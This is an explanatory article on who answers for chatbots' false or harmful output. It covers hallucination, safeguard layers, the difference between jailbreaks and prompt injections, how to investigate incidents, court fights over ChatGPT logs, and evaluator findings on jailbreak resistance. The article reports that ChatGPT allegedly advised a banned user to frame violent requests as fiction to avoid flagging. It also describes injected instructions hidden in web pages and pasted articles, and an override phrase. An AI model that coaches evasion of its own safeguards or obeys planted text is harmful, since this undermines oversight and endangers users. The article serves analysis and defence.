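# Who answers for a chatbot's false or harmful output when its safeguards can be bypassed

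## How chatbots answer, how they are made to refuse, and who stands behind them

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known, and businesses now use similar assistants in shops, banks, clinics and schoolwork. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and people sometimes get them to produce material their makers meant to withhold. When either kind of output causes harm, a court, a regulator or the company itself has to decide who is responsible.

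Several parties might have to answer for a chatbot's output. Suppose a company sells a recipe app whose chatbot runs on a model rented from OpenAI. OpenAI is the developer, because it trained the model and set its safeguards. The app company is the deployer, because it offers the chatbot to the public. The person who types a question is the user. If the chatbot reads web pages to find recipes, whoever wrote those pages may matter too, because their text enters the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, uses "developer" to mean a business customer, which in this example is the deployer.

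### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, units about as long as a word or a piece of one. From the tokens so far it calculates a probability for each token that might come next, the software selects one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

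Here x₁ is the first token and the bar means "given". The product measures how well a text fits the patterns in the training material. No term in it measures truth, so a model can write a false sentence that fits the patterns as fluently as a true one. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies bearing on accountability for language models, contrasts this with a database, which returns nothing when it holds no matching record. A language model returns text either way. That text could be "I don't know", so the question is why it is so often a wrong answer.

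When a chatbot generates a false statement as if it were fact, the error is usually called a hallucination. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any statement that the model's sources do not support, even one that happens to be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong title and named a different university.

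The explanation has two parts, which match the two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Generating only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and they turn this into a lower bound:

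error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The quantity m is how often the model misclassifies statements as valid or false when half are valid and half are random false ones. V/E is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each right date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pre-training. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, m approaches one half, the error rate of a coin toss, and the bound approaches an error rate of 100%. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, not to generating text one word at a time, which human speakers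 also do.

In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model to make it safer and more useful, and could teach it to admit ignorance. Most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average while "I don't know" earns zero. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 24% and 22%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison matters to who answers for a falsehood because the developer's choice of what to reward affects how often falsehoods appear, even though nobody there wrote them.

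### The layers of safeguards

An answer can be harmful even if it is accurate, such as correct instructions for a crime. Developers and deployers combine several safeguards against such answers, each of which acts on something different.

Safety training comes first and acts on the model itself. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), the researcher Peter Henderson explains that people known as red teams write queries to provoke bad behaviour, and the developer uses what they find to train the model to refuse. This makes a refusal more probable but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still only generates likely text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can never cover every situation and that a model has only the current conversation to go on, with little sign of the user's real circumstances or purpose.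 When OpenAI introduced its first Model Spec in 2024, it gave the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. A good answer would help a thief equally well. OpenAI called the thief's use "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", but a court need not share the company's view of who is to blame.

The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, which the software gives the model with each conversation and which users normally do not see. The recipe company might tell its chatbot to discuss only cooking and never to promise that a dish is free of allergens. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the software combines these instructions with the user's words into one text for the model. The system prompt therefore influences the answer but does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions. To strengthen it, OpenAI trains its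 models to put the company's own rules first, then the business customer's instructions, then the user's. Under this ranking, web pages, quoted passages and the results of tools (other programs the model can call) have no authority. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully behave this way.

Filters are separate programs that inspect a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does, and can block either. They work independently of the model's training. Most look for forbidden subjects, but a filter can also check for false claims. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example in which a program compares an answer with reference documents and finds support for three of its four claims. The score of 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a human reviewer. A higher threshold sends more good answers to review and a lower one lets more errors through,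 so Chaturvedi and colleagues say that whoever sets it should record and justify the choice. A filter with no reference documents can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, though this misses an error that the model repeats every time.

Account monitoring lets a company act against users based on more than a single exchange. OpenAI runs automated checks for policy breaches and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if someone faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single message would, but often only after the model has already answered. It also requires the company to run the service. Someone who downloads an openly published model can use it without monitoring or filters.

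Usage rules are the terms a developer sets for deployers and users. They don't block any output by themselves, and like every other layer of safeguards, they fail some of the time. They let the developer close an account, and after an injury the developer can cite them to argue that the user broke the rules.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The most useful way to classify attacks on these safeguards is by who supplied the text that defeated them. In a jailbreak, the user words a message so that the model gives what its safeguards should withhold. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but no solutions, and a school student tells it to disregard its instructions and solve the problem. If the tutor complies, the student has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, someone else places an instruction in material that the model reads, and the model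 follows it. For example, a recipe page might contain a line telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend the page author's cookbook. A cook who asks the app for a soup recipe then gets an advertisement, because the model has treated part of the page as an instruction.

Whether an attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection depends on who wrote the instruction, and that is sometimes not the person who pasted it. OpenAI describes a hypothetical user who copies an article on productivity into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, unaware that a postscript tells the assistant to search the user's email and forward private details to a stranger. This is a prompt injection because an outsider wrote the instruction. The distinction matters a great deal in deciding who answers for the output, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot helped produce it, while the user in OpenAI's example could be harmed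 by it.

Writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" in different senses, so anyone reading an incident report has to check which is meant. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks, calls the two ideas related and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. The trade publication SC World reports that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and that by 2025 it drew a clearer line between direct injection, by the user, and indirect injection, through outside material. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, from the teaching site Learn Prompting, draws the line differently, with prompt injection overriding the instructions of whoever built the application and jailbreaking bypassing the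 model's safety mechanisms. By that test, the student with the maths tutor committed a prompt injection. The test is useful to engineers, but it does not separate a user who attacks from a user under attack.

### What each party controls and can know

Blame and liability both tend to follow control and knowledge, and in the recipe app these lie in different hands.

| Party | Controls | Can know | Often cannot know |
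|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI) | Training, company-wide rules, monitoring | Results of its own tests; patterns of use on its service | Who the user is and what happens to the answer |
| Deployer (recipe company) | Choice of model, system prompt, connected documents and tools, added filters | Its customers, the setting, its own logs | Training data; instructions that the developer adds |
| User (the cook) | The question, and what to do with the answer | His or her own circumstances; the visible conversation | Either company's standing instructions |
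| Outsider (a page's author) | The text of the page | What the page contains | Which chatbots read it, and for whom |

Some of the gaps in the last column are surprising. OpenAI may insert instructions that the recipe company never sees, and may withhold the working notes that some models generate before they answer. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, and the user may not notice. If the recipe app worked the same way, a cook who mentioned a nut allergy an hour ago could be relying on a message that the model no longer receives. The product also changes after release, as developers update models and deployers rewrite prompts. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete view of how such a system behaves, and that the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one in use a week later. The evidence is therefore split between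 the developer, which holds test reports, and the deployer, which holds application logs.

One party can fill several roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, and a programmer who rents the model for private use is both deployer and user. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong and may invent quotations and sources. It is less clear how far a general warning shifts the risk onto someone who acts on a particular answer.

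### Accountable, responsible, liable

People use "accountability", "moral responsibility" and "liability" interchangeably, but confusing them can quickly lead to bad decisions about chatbots. Someone is accountable if others can demand an explanation from them and impose consequences if it is a bad one. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this definition from the scholar Mark Bovens, who described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator or professional body, that may question the actor and pass judgement. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could have done. Someone is liable if the law requires them to pay compensation, stop what they are doing or accept punishment. Liability is only one way of holding someone accountable.

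Suppose the recipe chatbot wrongly tells a cook that a sauce contains no nuts, and a guest falls ill. A food regulator may demand an explanation from the app company whether or not the company owes anyone money. If the applicable rule does not require fault, a court may order the company to pay even though its staff took every care. An employee who saw reports of the same error and kept quiet may deserve blame without being legally liable.

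The legal outcome is the least certain of these. Writing for Stanford HAI in October 2023, Henderson expected American claimants to struggle to hold developers liable. Constitutional free speech protection might cover a chatbot's output, and some designs might qualify for immunity under Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for what others post. He also thought a developer could argue that a person who got past the safeguards by elaborate prompting had broken the causal link between the model and the harm. The strength of that argument depends on whether the developer should have expected the attempt. Henderson's forecast assumed models that take no autonomous action in the world, but two years later OpenAI was writing rules for assistants that send email and book travel.

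Someone deciding a real case does best to establish first whether the output came from a plain error, the user's own wording, a planted instruction, or the deployer's setup. The next questions are what the safeguards could reasonably have stopped, and whether the chatbot itself can bear any responsibility or only the people and companies around it. The law differs by type of harm, so a false statement about a person, bad advice to a customer, help with a crime, and theft through planted text each need their own rules. Dividing the loss comes last because each party's share depends on the answers to all these questions.

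## Establishing why a chatbot gave a harmful answer

A harmful answer usually has one of five causes: the model made an ordinary mistake, the model met a harmful request that the user made openly, the user got past the safeguards with a jailbreak, an outsider planted an instruction in something the model read, or the deployer's own settings produced the answer. The parties rarely agree on which it was. A company facing a claim has a reason to call the case a jailbreak, because that turns attention to the user, and the injured person has a reason to call it anything else. Someone who has to decide between them can work in this order:

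1. Ask every company involved, in writing and at once, to keep its records. Users can delete chats, and companies may clear old logs on a schedule.
2. Copy out the exact words that did the harm, and decide whether they were false or accurate but dangerous.
3. Go through everything the model had in front of it when it answered, and note who wrote each part.
4. Look for a planted instruction and a fault in the deployer's settings before judging the user's wording. Either can make an innocent question look like an attack.
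5. Write down the cause, how good the evidence for it is, and any second cause. Many cases have two.

### Telling the five causes apart

An ordinary false answer responds to a plain question and has no support in anything the model read. Investigators can check for support by searching the documents the software fetched for the false claim. If the claim is there, the model repeated someone else's error, and the inquiry moves to whoever chose the document. Outdated facts are especially easy to misclassify. Chaturvedi and colleagues list events misplaced in time as a recurring type of hallucination, but a deployer's old price list can produce answers that look the same. A cook who asks why a sauce is nut-free, when it contains nuts, has supplied the error herself. A model that accepts her premise has still made an ordinary mistake, because she wasn't seeking anything the safeguards should withhold.

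In an open request, the user explicitly asks for something the safeguards should have withheld, and the model provides it. The user has not claimed a false identity, invented a scene or worked around an earlier refusal. Some open requests get past safety training without any trick, but people mistake them for jailbreaks because they assume that if the safeguards should have blocked the answer, the user must have defeated them. Persistence is harder to classify. A user who repeats a refused request in the same words has disguised nothing, even if the model answers on the fifth attempt, and the same is true of a user who truthfully explains a lawful purpose.

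The clearest sign of a jailbreak is text whose only purpose is to get around the safeguards, such as an order to disregard the rules or a claimed profession that the user never mentions again after the answer. The log often shows a refusal followed by the same request in a new framing. But a novelist might also ask how a character poisons a rival, get a refusal, and then explain that the question is for a book. She is probably sincere if she continues the plot after the answer and asks for what a reader would need to know. She probably isn't if real names and dates enter the story, or if she drops it once she has the practical details. These signs aren't conclusive, because some novelists research far more than they use.

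A user who disguises a harmful request as fiction may have got the idea from the chatbot. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT itself advised her, on the second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would not flag her again. If that is right, "jailbreak by the user" is an incomplete description, and an investigator who read only the later messages would miss ChatGPT's part in it.

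With a prompt injection, the answer contains something the user did not ask for, and a page, email or file that the model read contains a matching instruction. If the user pasted that material, the log may show the instruction as part of the user's own message, and a hurried reader can mistake it for a jailbreak. An abrupt change of style, or a match with text on a public page, suggests that someone else wrote it. An outsider can also hide an instruction from human eyes, for instance in white letters on a white background, so that a person who checks the page finds no instruction and wrongly blames the model. The investigator needs the text as the software received it that day, because the page's author may have edited it since. A page that gives the model a false fact without telling it what to do is a bad source rather than an injection.

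The deployer's settings are the most likely explanation when many customers received the same wrong answer to differently worded questions, or when complaints began on the day the deployer changed something. Settings include the system prompt, the connected documents, the choice of model and any filter the deployer switched off. For example, a chatbot told always to reassure customers will reassure them about allergies. Such answers can be mistaken for hallucinations because they look invented. A developer's model update can cause the same pattern, since it reaches many deployers at once. Comparing the date of the first complaint with both companies' change records helps to separate the two causes.

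### The evidence and who holds it

A screenshot is seldom enough for any of this. The useful records lie in several hands.

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, with times | Developer or deployer; the user has the visible part | The order of requests, refusals and rewordings |
| Model version | Developer; the deployer, if it kept a log | Which system gave the answer, and whether a rerun uses the same one |
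| System prompt, with past versions | Deployer; the developer for its own additions | Whether the settings caused the answer |
| Retrieved documents, as fetched | Deployer, or the contractor that built the search | Planted instruction, bad source or neither |
| Filter flags and what staff did about them | Whoever runs the filter | What the company noticed, and when |
| Account history | Whoever runs the accounts | Earlier bans, other accounts, stored memories |

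A small business that hired a contractor to build its chatbot may not hold the most important records. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish integrators, who build the search pipelines and interfaces, from deployers, who put the system into use. They also note that deployments routinely lack a traceable record of how the system produced a given output. Whether a missing record counts against the company that should have kept it depends on the law, and the EU has written rules on disclosure and burden of proof to address this.

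An outsider may have little evidence to start with, as a lawsuit in San Francisco shows. In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers' request for emergency measures, relies on the reports, his messages and voicemails, a screenshot, and emails to OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her. She learned from those emails that OpenAI had shut his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and then restored it. The filing lists the records that only OpenAI held: his complete logs, his account activity, the company's internal messages about the flag and the reinstatement, and its records on her own abuse report.

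Automated flags and chat titles don't establish why a chatbot gave a harmful answer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that an automated system flagged the man's account and a human reviewer decided the next day that the suspension was an error. Doe's lawyers say the flag was correct and the reviewer was mistaken, but nobody can check that without the conversations. The filing also cites a chat title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", as a sign of violent planning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, suggests that the title more likely referred to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnoea starves a fetus of oxygen. That explanation is offered as a guess, and the full conversation would presumably settle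 the question.

### What rerunning the prompt can prove

The obvious experiment is to type the same words again and see what comes back. It proves much less than people expect, mainly because the software samples its answers. Chaturvedi and colleagues work through a case in which ten answers to one clinical question fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. Their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the groups:

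−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Three equally common answers would give the maximum, ln 3 (about 1.10), so this model is at roughly 73% of it. Someone who asked once would most likely get the majority answer and miss the rare one, which may be the one the injured person received.

The developer may also have replaced the model since the harmful answer, sometimes without changing the product's name. ChatGPT can carry details from earlier chats into a new one, but an investigator's new account has no earlier chats. Earlier messages in the same conversation also affect the answer, so a tester who pastes in only the last of two hundred messages leaves out most of what the model was responding to.

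Suppose that a prompt really does produce the harmful answer 2% of the time. The chance of seeing no failure in 20 reruns is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so a company that reports 20 clean runs has reported almost nothing. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point either way, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of reruns needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753

Those 753 runs would contain about 15 failures. Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point would take about 3,000 runs. Even a 2% failure rate matters in practice, because about 200 of every 10,000 customers who ask the same question would get the harmful answer.

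Even a precise failure rate does not show why the model failed on a particular occasion. Reruns are more useful for two narrower purposes. If a plain prompt produces the harmful answer even once, that disproves a claim that only an attack could have produced it, though no number of clean runs can prove the claim. Running the same model version with and without the suspect sentence or setting can also show whether that element matters. Often only the developer can still run the old version, so the other side should ask for the complete results, including the runs that went well.

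### Court disputes over access to chat logs

Because the companies hold the logs, claimants have had to ask judges for them. In Doe's case, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on 13 April 2026 to give the man's logs to her lawyers within four days and to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April. The man was not a party, and the court did not hear him. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose raised a free speech problem, and The Volokh Conspiracy agreed that this was a serious concern. That argument was about the lockout, but the logs were also the man's private conversations, and OpenAI, the defendant, was the only party in court with any reason to speak for him.

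Kahn's order gave the logs to one side's lawyers. Whether the public may read such records is a separate question, which arose in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. In that litigation, victims' families, survivors, the province of British Columbia and a school district allege, among other things, that OpenAI should have warned the police. OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in Northern California, to keep the account's full history sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages of messages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive passages.

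On 3 December 2026 Corley refused a blanket seal. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that much of the material was already public, that neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions were pending. She allowed redaction of operational guidance on explosives and other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content because the chatbot's replies to a user who identified herself as a minor are central to the case. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the largely unredacted complaints were due on 8 December, while the parties had seven days to discuss cuts to the exhibit containing the full logs and another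 fourteen to file a joint motion.

OpenAI had also invoked the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits what online services may disclose from users' messages. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that the Act does cover chatbots, and that the authorities therefore need a warrant for prompts and responses. Corley ruled only on what OpenAI had shown, so a court that hears a fuller argument could still agree with the Center.

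Figures that OpenAI drew from the same account show why the other side wants the logs themselves. In asking Corley to dismiss the suits, the company said that daily use fell from about 30 messages to about three from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district counted more than 29,000 messages. An earlier Infobae report gives both totals without explaining the difference. Both could be accurate if one covers only the user's messages or a different period. Either way, OpenAI's count doesn't show how ChatGPT replied.

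Regulators have also met resistance when seeking records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September 2026 to produce records of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's interactions with its applications, and the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

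A copyright case in New York has gone furthest on who gets to search the logs. The New York Times and other publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identities removed. OpenAI then proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that Wang considered the logs relevant partly to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence, which is a dispute about what produced the outputs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the practical objection that if one party controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match,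 the other cannot tell whether the results are complete.

Millions of people who had nothing to do with the case wrote those chats, and Stein called their privacy interests sincere. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that he was satisfied by a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting use of the material. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had misstated its ability to search its data for two years. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In a case with one injured customer and one conversation, it is sensible to request the original log with its timestamps rather than a company's summary of it.

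### An invented conversation, sorted

Suppose a woman called Mara tells a recipe app's chatbot that she is writing a short story in which a cook wins back an old friend over dinner, and asks for a menu. The chatbot suggests chicken with a particular brand of red pepper sauce. Mara replies that she will try it herself on Saturday, mentions that her friend Jonas cannot eat nuts, and asks whether the sauce is all right for him. The chatbot tells her that it is free of nuts and suitable for every diet. The sauce contains ground almonds, and Jonas ends up in hospital. Mara has a screenshot of her opening message and the final answer. The company points out that its system prompt forbids any promise about allergens, and says that she used fiction to get round the rule.

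The investigator has the company preserve its logs and copies out the harmful statement, which is false. The investigator then lists who wrote each text the chatbot received. The company wrote the system prompt, Mara wrote her messages, and the sauce maker wrote a web page that the app fetched. The app's log has a copy of the page from that evening. The page lists almonds as an ingredient and contains a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to describe the maker's sauces as suitable for every diet.

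The system prompt does not explain the answer, because it contained the opposite instruction. However, the company let the app read any website and did not check the text that came back, so the settings are listed as a possible second cause. The full conversation rules out a jailbreak, because by the time Mara asked about nuts, she was talking about a real dinner and wanted to be warned of any danger. She also did not ask for anything harmful, which rules out an open request for harmful output.

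The false answer could still be an ordinary mistake, since models sometimes contradict an ingredient list they have been given. The log records the model version, which the developer still runs, so the investigator replays the whole conversation 300 times with the hidden line and 300 times without it. The false answer appears in 96 runs with the line (32%) and 6 without it (2%). Three hundred runs are too few to measure the 2% rate precisely, but the 30-point gap is far too wide to be chance. If the test reproduced the conditions of that evening, about 15 in every 16 false answers given with the line would not have occurred without it.

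The investigator therefore records a prompt injection by the sauce maker as the cause, on good but incomplete evidence, and the company's unchecked web access as a contributing cause. Mara could also have read the label on the jar, but that affects how to divide the loss, not why the chatbot answered as it did. These records do not show whether the company could reasonably have caught the hidden line before the answer reached her.

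## What safeguards can be expected to stop

Whether the recipe company should have caught the sauce maker's hidden line depends on what its safeguards could have done. The same question matters in many other claims, because someone who alleges carelessness usually has to show that the company didn't take the precautions a careful company in its position would have taken. Nobody has yet built a safeguard that stops every harmful answer. Evaluators have measured how hard different safeguards are to bypass, and some fail against a trick that anyone can look up, while others take an expert most of a working day to defeat.

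### Why safety training fails

Safety training has two aims that conflict, because developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer legitimate ones, and the two kinds of request can be worded identically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, includes biology tests that measure both aims. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every row. Dual-use requests are those whose answers could serve either research or weapons.

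| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response to the most dangerous requests | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe response to dual-use requests | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| No needless refusal of harmless requests | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

From the first model to the second, needless refusals fell sharply and both safety scores fell slightly. With Astra, the safety scores rose sharply, but needless refusals doubled from 0.011 to 0.022. Better training can improve safety and reduce needless refusals at the same time, and OpenAI reports that kind of gain for Astra across its wider safety tests. At any given time, though, the company still has to choose how to balance the two.

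Deciding whether to fulfil a request is easier when the user's identity is known. Security staff and attackers both often need code that demonstrates a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of such requests under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Ordinary chatbots have no such vetting.

Developers can train a model on only a finite number of example requests, so the model has to generalise from them to wordings that nobody thought of. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The comparison may also overstate the improvement because, according to OpenAI's system card, attacker programs wrote the company's fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier models.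 To check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker program that had supplied no training data.

Long conversations make safeguards harder to maintain. Everything already in the conversation affects the next answer, so a model that has gone along with a story for two hundred messages may keep going along with it. The user can also adjust to each refusal, and a harmful purpose may never appear in any one message. OpenAI describes self-harm and violence cases in which the danger becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole, and cyberattacks that a user assembles from individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts. OpenAI therefore tests with simulated users who respond to the model's answers, and it counts every answer in the conversation. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests for mental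 health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the scores do not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

Because training leaves these gaps, developers add filters. OpenAI scans conversations with a fast program that spots sensitive topics, which passes flagged material to a slower one that judges the answer against the rules. It trains the biology filters separately from the model, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. The arithmetic shows why this matters. If a model answers one disguised request in 20, a filter misses one harmful answer in 50, and the two fail independently, then

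1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000

of the disguised requests succeed. If every disguise that fools the model also fools the filter, the rate is one in 20, the same as with no filter at all. A company that defends itself by listing its layers of safeguards should be able to say whether it tested them together.

### What the evaluators found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the fullest public record from an evaluator outside the companies. The Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023, some of them in partnership with their developers. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. Xander Davies, one of its researchers, distinguishes this from getting a model to say something toxic once. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he compares a universal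 jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information. The team had found one in every system it tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The Institute's most quoted result compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The Institute attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, including better safety training, live monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of weaknesses.

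That comparison covers requests for help with biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and only two systems. The Institute doesn't name them, so readers can't tell how much any particular company improved. The timing measures how long an expert takes to make the model comply, not whether a beginner could use the answer. The Institute expects that a beginner would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Once someone has published an attack, however, a beginner may only need to copy it. The seven-hour figure for biology also doesn't indicate how a chatbot will handle a teenager in distress or a request to forge a medical report.

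Safeguards in other areas were much weaker. Davies put the time needed to bypass them at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that a model answered some harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. Openly published models were even harder to defend, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't repair a copy it no longer hosts. Davies estimated that bypassing their safeguards took 15 times less effort.

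A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack. When the Institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack in a public competition, the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into building and testing them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if a weaker program is monitoring it, since the model may be able to interpret input that the monitor can't.

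The Institute's testers continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in the model's cyberattack safeguards in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The trade site Forkast reports the same finding. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and OpenAI says it reproduced and countered the specific attacks the testers had reported.

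An independent test that July reached a more favourable result for the same model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol can both be right, because OpenAI had countered the attacks found before launch, and a government team working with the developer may well have had more time and access than FAR.AI's budget allowed.

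One measured part of OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. Its testers could read the model's working notes and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures. The company still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. Its stated goal is to make finding them take a lot of resources.

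### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 raised the question of how much a single bypass should count against a developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing it and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak.

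Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it then tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and it calls the finding minor for that reason. It had also built a safety margin into its filters, which block many requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only routine work. Before the suspension, internal and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

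Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. But the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and an older model answers them.

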